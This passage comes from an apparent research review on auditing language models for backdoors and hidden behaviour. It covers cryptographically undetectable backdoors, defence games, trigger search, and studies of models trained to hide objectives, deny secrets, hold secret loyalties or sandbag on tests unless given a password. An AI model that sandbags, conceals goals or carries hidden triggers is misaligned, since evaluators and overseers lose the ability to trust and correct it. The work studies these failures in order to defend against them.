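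Some models were so easy to manipulate that the ranking meant little. In one classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". To tell planted triggers from such accidental ones, Hughes and colleagues turned to the weights. They start with a number B, which measures how strongly the activations on an input x point in a direction associated with refusing a request (or with another behaviour of concern). They then calculate

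M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers. M describes how a small change to the input alters B's sensitivity to each weight. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such effect. On a request that the model refuses, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls.

For each candidate, the test divides σ₁ with the candidate in the prompt by σ₁ without it. The ratio was above 0.8 for most of the accidental triggers and below 0.8 for nearly all of the planted ones. The test therefore provides evidence about whether a string produces the behaviour because of tampering, which success rates alone cannot show. It can only be applied to candidates that the auditor has already found.

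A phrase with a low ratio is not necessarily the one the attacker chose. In a model with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the behaviour up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The backdoor had spread to prominent American politicians in general. This would help an auditor determine whether the model was compromised, but could mislead them about which politician the attacker had in mind.

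Hughes and colleagues also trained some backdoors with a penalty for changing the model's activations on clean inputs, much as Haselhorst and colleagues did. For backdoors that disable refusals, the penalty reduced the trigger's average success rate from about 39% to 9%. Backdoors that made the model's tone negative survived much better, with a success rate of about 68% once the researchers excluded the largest models, which the training had ruined. Hiding a backdoor from an auditor who compares activations thus seems to weaken it by an amount that depends on what the backdoor does.

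## Backdoors that the weights contain but do not give up

Cryptography can hide a backdoor much better than the evasive training in these experiments did. An auditor can have all of a network's weights, which completely determine its behaviour, and still have no feasible way to tell whether someone has planted a backdoor.

### Clean and backdoored weights that look alike

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own data, but the company may have kept a secret key that shows how to alter a few digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

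Such a backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that reads the whole network can tell honest training from dishonest training noticeably better than by guessing. It is black-box undetectable if the same is true of efficient algorithms that can only query it.

If one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a black-box undetectable backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might notice the added mechanism but could not feasibly find an input that triggers it.

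The white-box theorem covers only two families of networks, both with one hidden layer of random weights that training leaves alone:

- In random Fourier feature networks, the hidden units apply a cosine. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case.
- In random ReLU networks, the theorem assumes that it is hard to detect a planted clique, a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

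In both cases the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing those numbers does not help the auditor, because the tampered numbers also look random. A client who demands proof that the training ran correctly therefore also has to control where the random numbers come from, for instance by supplying them.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof depends heavily on this setting. The clean weights come from a known random distribution, which sets a definite standard for what a clean network looks like. Ordinary deep networks have no such standard. Later work used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend the result to arbitrary networks and language models, but that kind of obfuscation is still impractical. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural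 Networks*, add that even the honest models in that work must contain obfuscated circuits. They also note that the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its owner less power than an outsider can get without the key.

Their own theorem covers deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses the input. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could make a classifier miss something it should flag. If the network has n inputs and m first-layer units, an auditor with unlimited computing power who is looking for the backdoor can beat guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 units, that is roughly 10%.

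Unlimited computing power helps so little because clean networks have the same weakness. An exhaustive search would find a suitable change to the input for a clean network or a backdoored one. With the backdoored network, somebody already knows such a change, but the weights contain almost no trace of that. The auditor therefore lacks both the computing power to find the weakness and the information to tell whether anyone planted it.

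### A game between an attacker and a defender

An auditor who cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when one arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game. It is played with a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all the networks with a given architecture:

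1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which it is.

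The defender has white-box access to the function it receives and can run it on random inputs from D. It receives only one of the two functions, so it cannot compare them. Random guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The secret-input programs from the first section show why the trigger must be random. Under the rules, the attacker first commits to a program with some secret. The random trigger almost certainly differs from that secret, so this program outputs 0 on it. The backdoored program must output 1 on the trigger, so its secret has to be the trigger. The defender therefore wins almost every time by checking whether the output on the trigger is 1.

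If the attacker could pick the trigger, or see it before choosing f, it could make x* the secret of the original program and give the backdoored program some other random secret. The two programs would still disagree on x*, but the attacker would have removed a special case instead of adding one. Whichever pair the defender received, it would see a program with a random secret and an unrelated input on which the output is 0, so no method could beat guessing.

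This rule limits what the theorems say about real attacks, because an attacker may have one particular trigger in mind.

### Defence with unlimited computing

How well a defender with unlimited computing power can do depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. The secret-input programs have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label any one input 0 or 1, but no program outputs 1 on two different inputs.

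Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class with VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence therefore nearly always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1/d. If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, make them equally likely, and flip the label of the trigger. The labels of the other inputs then give no hint of what the trigger's label should be.

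Christiano and colleagues prove the positive half with a voting method:

1. The defender runs the function it received on m − 1 random inputs and records the labels.
2. From these labels alone, it predicts the label of the suspicious input. A known prediction method is wrong with probability at most d/m on a random input.
3. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, it reports a trigger.

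The samples must be large enough for accurate predictions, but small enough that most of them contain no input on which f and f* differ. The proof sets the sample size m to about 1/(5ε).

For example, let d = 100 and ε = one in a million, so m is about 200,000. Each sample then has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input, and a prediction from unaltered labels is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. If the function is clean, the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.1%. If it has a backdoor, the majority is right unless altered samples spoil at least a quarter of the votes or faulty predictions do. With 2,000 votes, the first has a probability below one in 20,000 and the second at most 0.2%. Averaged over the coin flip, the defender wins about 99.85% of the time.

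This method doesn't use the weights, but it needs 400 million queries, which would take about 15 months at ten a second. An unlimited defender who also reads the weights can reduce the failure rate by at most a constant factor, so in this game weight access adds little information for anyone who can make that many queries. However, the prediction method takes exponential time, so a real defender could not use it.

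### Defence with limited computing

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class from random labelled examples, that class is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the algorithm to make the predictions and vote as before.

Some classes of functions are defendable but not learnable. Suppose each function in a class looks random, but its code may contain an explicit exception for one input. No efficient learner can predict the function, but a defender can read the code and check whether a suspicious input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues prove that such a class exists for programs that can read from a shared random table, and conjecture that a similar class exists without the table.

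Efficient defence is impossible for polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated keyed pseudorandom function, and the backdoored version differs from it on a single input. An efficient defender who has all the code can do only negligibly better than guessing.

The information is nevertheless in the weights. A defender with unlimited computing power could find the key from the outputs, as in the first section, then calculate the correct output for the suspicious input and notice the mismatch. A defender with ordinary computing power could do the same check if they had the original key. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly help an auditor hindered by obfuscation.

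Decision trees are the opposite case, because a defender who can read the code needs very little computation. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2^−k of them.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^−60. If the trigger ends at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the backdoored one, the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. These make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 60. A random trigger has at most about a one-in-a-million chance (1,000/2^30) of reaching depth 30 or more in the original tree. If it ends at a shallower depth there, it must reach depth 31 or more in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore run the tree once and report a trigger if the input ends at depth 30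 or more.

This method needs no sample inputs, whereas known ways to learn decision trees need at least as many samples as there are input bits. Since a defender who can choose queries can learn such trees in polynomial time, the code offers a computational advantage here. The proof covers only uniformly random inputs.

Checks of this kind do not always work on other programs. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, discovered by Thomas Read, that differs from a clean one on a single input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate receives each combination of incoming values at least one-eighth of the time. The trigger therefore produces no rare combination at any single gate, and an auditor who checked for rare patterns one gate at a time would miss it. No one yet knows whether efficient defence is possible for formulas in general.

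### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user may be able to get correct answers from a network without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for removing a backdoor's effects without detecting it. These methods need only queries, and for some types of task they work even if no efficient algorithm could detect the backdoor from the weights.

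Suppose that the correct output is a linear function of n input numbers. The network computes it accurately on most inputs, but an attacker may have chosen its outputs on the rest. To get an answer for some input x*, the defender takes these steps:

1. Pick two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each point by itself is distributed like an ordinary random input.
2. Query the network at both points, and extend the straight line through the two outputs to x*.
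3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The defender never uses the network's own answer at x*. If the network is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least 98% of the pairs are free of tampering, so the attacker has almost no chance of controlling the median. The number of queries does not grow with n, whereas the number of labelled examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least linearly with n.

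But x* usually lies far from the two points, so small errors grow when the defender extends the line. Under the basic guarantee, they can grow by a factor of up to 20n, where n is the number of input numbers. With 1,000 input numbers, an answer within 0.1 of the truth requires a network that is accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this growth for data with harmless noise and extend the basic method to polynomials, for which the errors grow much faster.

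Another of their methods cleans a whole model. It applies to functions of n bits that depend on a limited number of strong patterns, such as decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of n. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then re-estimates their strengths from trustworthy data. The attacker's choices do not affect the result. The suspect model still saves work if, as researchers conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from random examples alone.

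Unlike in the defendability game, the attacker can choose x* freely, but the defender has to know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers follow a simple rule of a known type. These assumptions may be realistic for some prediction tasks, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a language model's answers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed averaging the network's outputs over small random changes to the input, a defence that assumes less about the rule. It works only if the random changes are larger than the attacker's. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the outputs throughout the neighbourhood of a chosen input, so their own method queries points far from that input.

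### Does ordinary training hide anything this well?

An obvious objection to the impossibility results is that they concern networks somebody designed to hide a secret. Ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps to fit examples and seems unlikely to produce cryptography by accident.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this for attackers who can influence training only through the labels of examples. If training on such examples produces a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install.

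Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, took the remainder after division by 1,024, and checked whether it was at least 512. After training with 10,000 triggers, the results on new lists were as follows, where 0.5 is guessing:

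| Rule | Accuracy of the attacker's backdoor | Accuracy of the defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but did not learn to recognise new triggers. Three published attacks based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics behaved like the easy rule, and the defender reconstructed them about as accurately as the attacker had installed them.

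This is good evidence against cryptographic hiding through poisoned labels, but it depends on the defender already having representative triggers, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko obtained examples by running a trigger search on the backdoored model. When a trigger had to contain one or two particular strings, reconstruction worked as well as with the true labels. When it had to contain ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

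The theorem also does not cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights directly. Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor was planted by some means other than poisoned labels, and cites work from 2024 that built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. An auditor who does not trust the developer cannot assume that the weights came from ordinary training.

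Worst-case theorems limit what an auditor can promise. If their assumptions hold, no efficient test can reliably tell clean networks from backdoored ones in the affected families. A guarantee for those families has to rely on something besides the weights, such as verified training with trustworthy random numbers. The theorems still allow a test to catch most of the backdoors that attackers actually plant, so the successes of trigger search and activation analysis do not contradict them.

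Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse-engineer such networks. They are interested in models that learn to behave well only when they seem to be in training. Defences based on learning are less reassuring against such models, because a similar learning process would have produced the problem.

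### The lattice assumptions after 2026

Several results in 2026 tested the assumption behind the theorem on random Fourier features. That theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which have no special structure. Many practical encryption systems instead use module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes the systems faster but may also help an attacker.

In November, Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. At the sizes in current standards, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and some of its other results strengthen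 the theoretical case for them. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the new algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

A draft that Daniel Simon posted in August would have been a more direct threat. It described a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would also have applied to the unstructured form of learning with errors, the problem about noisy linear equations. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* that Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved nine days later that the algorithm cannot work. Simon revised the draft in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their proof.

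*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) makes some progress against unstructured problems, with an algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n). The divisor ln ln n grows only from about 1.9 for n = 1,000 to 2.6 for n = 1,000,000, so the running time remains close to exponential. This result is consistent with the undetectability theorem, which rules out only polynomial-time detectors. Faster algorithms of this kind could still force an attacker to use a larger network to hide a backdoor equally well.

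The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has had even less effect so far. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting, uses the refutation to derive an attack on some structured versions of Learning with Errors, but only at astronomical sizes.

The theorem's lattice assumption thus still stands. Refuting it would undermine the proof for random Fourier features but not the one for random ReLU networks, which instead assumes that planted cliques are hard to find. All these hardness assumptions imply that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. Bogdanov and colleagues need their lattice assumption only to show that outsiders cannot find the weakness. Their proof that the weights barely reveal the tampering needs no such assumption, so better algorithms cannot overturn it.

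## Audits that compare levels of access

Worst-case theorems do not show how much the weights help an auditor of an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues think the weights help a great deal, and that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. They consider many query-based attacks to be only indirect versions of gradient searches. They add that fine-tuning can restore harmful abilities that a developer has tried to train away. They also argue that an auditor who understands a network's internals may be able to show that a failure is unlikely, whereas one with only queries can only look for examples of it.

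They illustrate this last point with a model that may pander to its users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor with access to the activations can also check whether a classifier can infer the user's politics from them. If it can't, the model probably doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics. The strength of this evidence depends on the classifier, though, because a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complex form.

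Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some query-based attacks compete well with gradient methods on language models. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) object in *Fade to grey* that white-box methods need tailoring to each system, whereas query methods work on any system, and that an auditor who relies on more information from the developer gives the developer more to manipulate. For example, a developer can hand over a data sample that passes a fairness test and that the auditor cannot tell from an honest one.

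Researchers have measured what auditors achieve with these techniques in practice by planting hidden behaviours in models and giving auditors different kinds of access.

### Teams searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

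The experiment therefore cannot show how much the weights contributed. A team can search training documents for signs of an objective without looking at the weights. The weights may well have helped, since Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective, while asking the model directly never did. But the experiment had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with only queries.

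### An auditing agent with different tools

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into some models with conversations that demonstrated it and into others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a stronger or a weaker method.

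The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with the model and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

Three of the tools use only text that the model produces. With prefilling, the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. With text completion, it continues a piece of plain text outside any conversation. Each tool also had an assisted version, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts and the agent received all the results. The overall success rates included the following:

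| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated query-based auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent tried four other white-box tools. One was a second kind of steering, which pushed the activations towards those that accompany confessions. Another was a sparse autoencoder. The third was the logit lens, which applies the network's final layer to activations from an earlier one to show which tokens those activations make likely. The fourth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words.

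The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the same weaker training. With the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on models trained on documents and by 3.8 points on models trained on conversations.

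An agent with a white-box tool could still chat with the model, so a lower success rate must mean that the agent used the tool badly, not that the activations contained less information than the answers. No agent had both a white-box tool and an assisted query tool, although anyone who holds the weights can use both. The results therefore show which single tool helped this agent most, but not how much an auditor gains from the weights.

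### Models that give themselves away

The query tools did so well partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours. Assisted text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and 82.6% with the stronger. These models had learned about their behaviour from documents, and a model that continues plain text can produce more text of that kind. On conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

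User sampling can expose training data in a similar way. One of the behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When a model with this behaviour had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

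In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that use a secret but deny knowing it. One model gives hints about a secret word, another follows instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt, and a third knows the user's gender. A small language model has to guess the secret. It is told what kind of secret to look for, and for the gender model it only has to choose between two answers.

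When the researchers asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling let the auditor find the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. If an answer has to begin with words like "My secret is", the most likely continuation is often the secret. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the auditor's guesses in these two cases, but by less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations during a refusal may contain little trace of it. Almost no method worked on the secret word at first, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Combining prefilling and user sampling with a request for the word in another language worked notably better.

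An earlier draft of the paper reported much better white-box results for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues traced these to a flaw in their training data, which contained no unrelated conversations and so biased the model's activations far too strongly towards the secret. In the revised experiment, they added at least ten times as much ordinary conversation, and the white-box tools then revealed little about the word on direct questions.

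### Useful tools in clumsy hands

An agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool produces. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents with the unassisted text-completion tool never called it in two thirds of runs. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often made it begin with words it would probably have used anyway. The assisted versions did better because they generated varied prompts automatically, so the agent didn't have to think of them.

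Some tools distracted the agent from approaches that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these false confessions. Petri had a similar effect even though it uses only queries. Agents that read its transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to test ideas from the transcripts, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

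In other cases the agent saw relevant evidence but did not recognise what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases and did nothing else. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code in response.

The same kind of tool was useful when the clue was easier to interpret. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. Features about AI governance and criticism of government helped it succeed in eight runs, and descriptions from the activation oracle helped it succeed in 14. It succeeded in 15 runs with assisted prefilling and in 15 with assisted text completion, so even here the white-box tools didn't reveal anything that queries could not.

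### Small models and common faults

Queries can be enough to find a fault that affects many inputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained 8 models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a certain group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an implausible jump in risk at a particular age, blood pressure or delay before treatment in the trial.

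The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could run calculations and query the models but could not see their weights. It examined each flawed copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Liu and Yang also wrote a program to look for these three kinds of flaw using only queries, and it found all 24. None of the flaws was rare. For example, each group with underestimated risk contained 6% to 13% of the patients, so a hundred random patients would usually include several of its members.

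The auditor also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the planned test, although most of those that failed described real but small irregularities.

Liu and Yang gave the auditor the weights of only two models, both neural networks. With the weights, its descriptions accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when it had only queries. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the experiment did not test whether the weights would help find flaws. In an earlier study of simulated networks, however, the same researchers found that a language model with a calculator audited equally well with or without the weights.

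### Detecting hidden abilities by fine-tuning

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to decide which of them were sandbagging. There were two:

- Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tests unless the prompt contained a password.
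- Oak, also made from Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed only on hacking challenges. It did better if the descriptions of its software tools used two-space indentation instead of the usual four.

The red team gave two of the three harmless models odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, added to make it look like a larger model.

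In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could use queries and probes but not gradients or fine-tuning. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. It suspected Oak, but it also put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models and recommended only Cedar, which was sandbagging, for use.

The blue team had relied mainly on transcripts and on prompts meant to improve the models' performance. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to match the output probabilities of a genuinely weaker model. The prompts often improved the harmless models as much as they improved Cedar.

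Probes for deception gave a useful signal. Their scores for Cedar were consistently high across many tests, and no other model showed this pattern. But double negatives also set the probes off, and the probe on Oak did not work. The blue team could not tell how far to trust the probes, so it gave them little weight in its decision.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem, written by a stronger model. Cedar's performance rose sharply, and the team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on a hacking challenge. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on a single example would have raised Oak's score on these challenges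 by about 35 percentage points.

An improvement after fine-tuning does not prove sandbagging. One of the harmless models gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a trusted reference model gained 10 on a reasoning test. The size of the improvement is also a poor measure of what a model was hiding, because Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points. Fine-tuning brought out the sandbagging models' full abilities more reliably than it identified those models. To use it, an auditor needs a correct solution to the right kind of problem. Training on other tasks brought out Cedar's abilities but did not help Oak with the hacking challenges.

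Fine-tuning gives the auditor evidence that ordinary answers do not, because models that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. A query with the password would also have exposed Cedar, but the password was a string of special tokens that the original model's training had never used, and an auditor would be very unlikely to guess it.

An auditor can fine-tune a model without a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but they note that OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an interface. The developer has to run the training and let the auditor test the fine-tuned model.

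### What a hint is worth

Auditors with the same access can also differ in what they already know. Lamerton and Roger tested this with three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. They trained each to encourage users to take extreme action on behalf of a particular politician, but only when the users already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. They then tried five query methods, including direct questions, prefilling and user sampling. The auditor's prompts reflected one of five levels of knowledge:

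1. Models can have hidden objectives.
2. Models can have secret loyalties.
3. The loyalty appears in a specified situation.
4. The loyalty is to a specified politician.
5. Both the situation and the politician are known.

At the first three levels, none of the methods detected the loyalty in any of the three models. There were 30 responses for each method at each level, or 450 per model. If these were independent, the upper limit on the detection rate would be about 0.7% by the rule of three, but they came from only 150 different prompts, so the actual limit is higher.

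When the auditor knew the politician's identity, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% of responses from the smallest and largest models and 17% from the middle one. Prefilling still found nothing, although it had been one of the best methods in Cywiński and colleagues' experiments.

An auditor who knew everything could produce the behaviour more easily, but this did not necessarily help attribute it to a loyalty. At the fifth level, Petri's conversations produced the behaviour in 40% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. The original version of the smallest model, which had no planted loyalty, gave similar responses in 70% of cases, so an auditor could have mistaken an ordinary willingness to go along with the user for a secret loyalty.

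No auditor in this study had white-box access, so it leaves open whether the weights would have revealed the loyalty that queries missed. The results show that comparing auditors is unfair if only one of them knows whom the model might favour.

### Other differences between the auditors

The auditors in these studies also differed in how much computing they could use. Sheshadri and colleagues counted only the text that the agent wrote towards its limit, so an assisted query tool could generate many more prompts and answers without using up that limit. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle examined activations from 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts involved the hidden behaviour, the activations may have contained little evidence of it. With the assisted query tools, the agent could instead tell the second model what kind of prompts to write.

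The auditor's skill also matters. Cywiński and colleagues' auditors had only four or eight billion parameters. Too much white-box information at once might have confused them, so the researchers split the task into stages for two of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of assistance may matter less as agents improve. A more capable auditor might also learn more from the activations.

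Those who hide a behaviour may be freer to evade some audit methods than others. In the sandbagging contest, the red team could train its models to defeat query-based tests, but the rules barred it from training them against white-box detectors. It could only add behaviours that it expected to confuse those detectors. This probably made the probes look better, relative to the query methods, than they would have against an unrestricted red team.

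Training a model to have a hidden behaviour can also change it in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks. The logit lens revealed more about the quirks in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage from training can therefore make a white-box method look worse than it is. Unusual activations, like those in the first secret-word models, can make it look better than it is.

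Such damage can affect query methods as well. Wang and colleagues describe a model with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The model's makers had trained it to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and it gave no reason when an auditor asked it to explain a decision. A retrained version could explain its decisions and was easier to audit.

Results on planted behaviours may also not apply to natural ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that already censor certain topics instead of planting a secret. The techniques it tests include prefilling and "abliteration", which changes a model's internals to stop it refusing.

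### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would randomly assign auditors of similar skill to work either with the weights or with queries alone. Both groups would have the same training data, or none, and the same hints, working time and computing budget. The group with the weights would also have every query tool given to the other group. Otherwise the test would compare two sets of tools, as *AuditBench* does. The group with only queries would need the best query tools available, since a gain over weak prompts would be weak evidence that access to the weights helps.

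The people who plant the behaviours in the models should be equally free to hide them from both groups of auditors, and should use several training methods. The test should also include clean models that went through the same training without the hidden behaviour, like those Hughes and colleagues trained for each type of backdoor. The score has to count false alarms, because an auditor who reported a problem in every model would find all the planted behaviours.

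Even a fair comparison, with the same budget for both groups, would not show whether the weights provided extra information or only saved computation. To find out, researchers could keep the query group's answers fixed and give the group more computing power to analyse them. If the group then caught up, the advantage was computational. If it caught up only after sending more queries, the original answers had probably lacked the necessary information. If it never caught up, the cause could be missing information, too little computing power or inadequate methods, because no real auditor has unlimited computing power or knows every way to analyse the answers.

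None of the studies meets all these conditions. The sandbagging contest came closest to a realistic audit, with a determined opponent and clean models that could cause false alarms. But the same team carried out both phases on the same five models, so by the time it could fine-tune them, it already had 160 hours of experience with them.

### What outside evaluators receive

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that companies had somewhat improved the access they give outside evaluators of their most capable models. Some evaluators could read the models' chains of reasoning and had more time than before. But access was still inconsistent, and evaluators often could not verify what the developers told them. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The blue team in the sandbagging contest had the equivalent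 of six working weeks for one person, and still ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on the task that would have exposed it.

The European Union's code of practice says that "appropriate" access may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

| Standard in the code | Access to the model | Information about it | Suggested use |
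|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | Models with much greater abilities than earlier ones |
| More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

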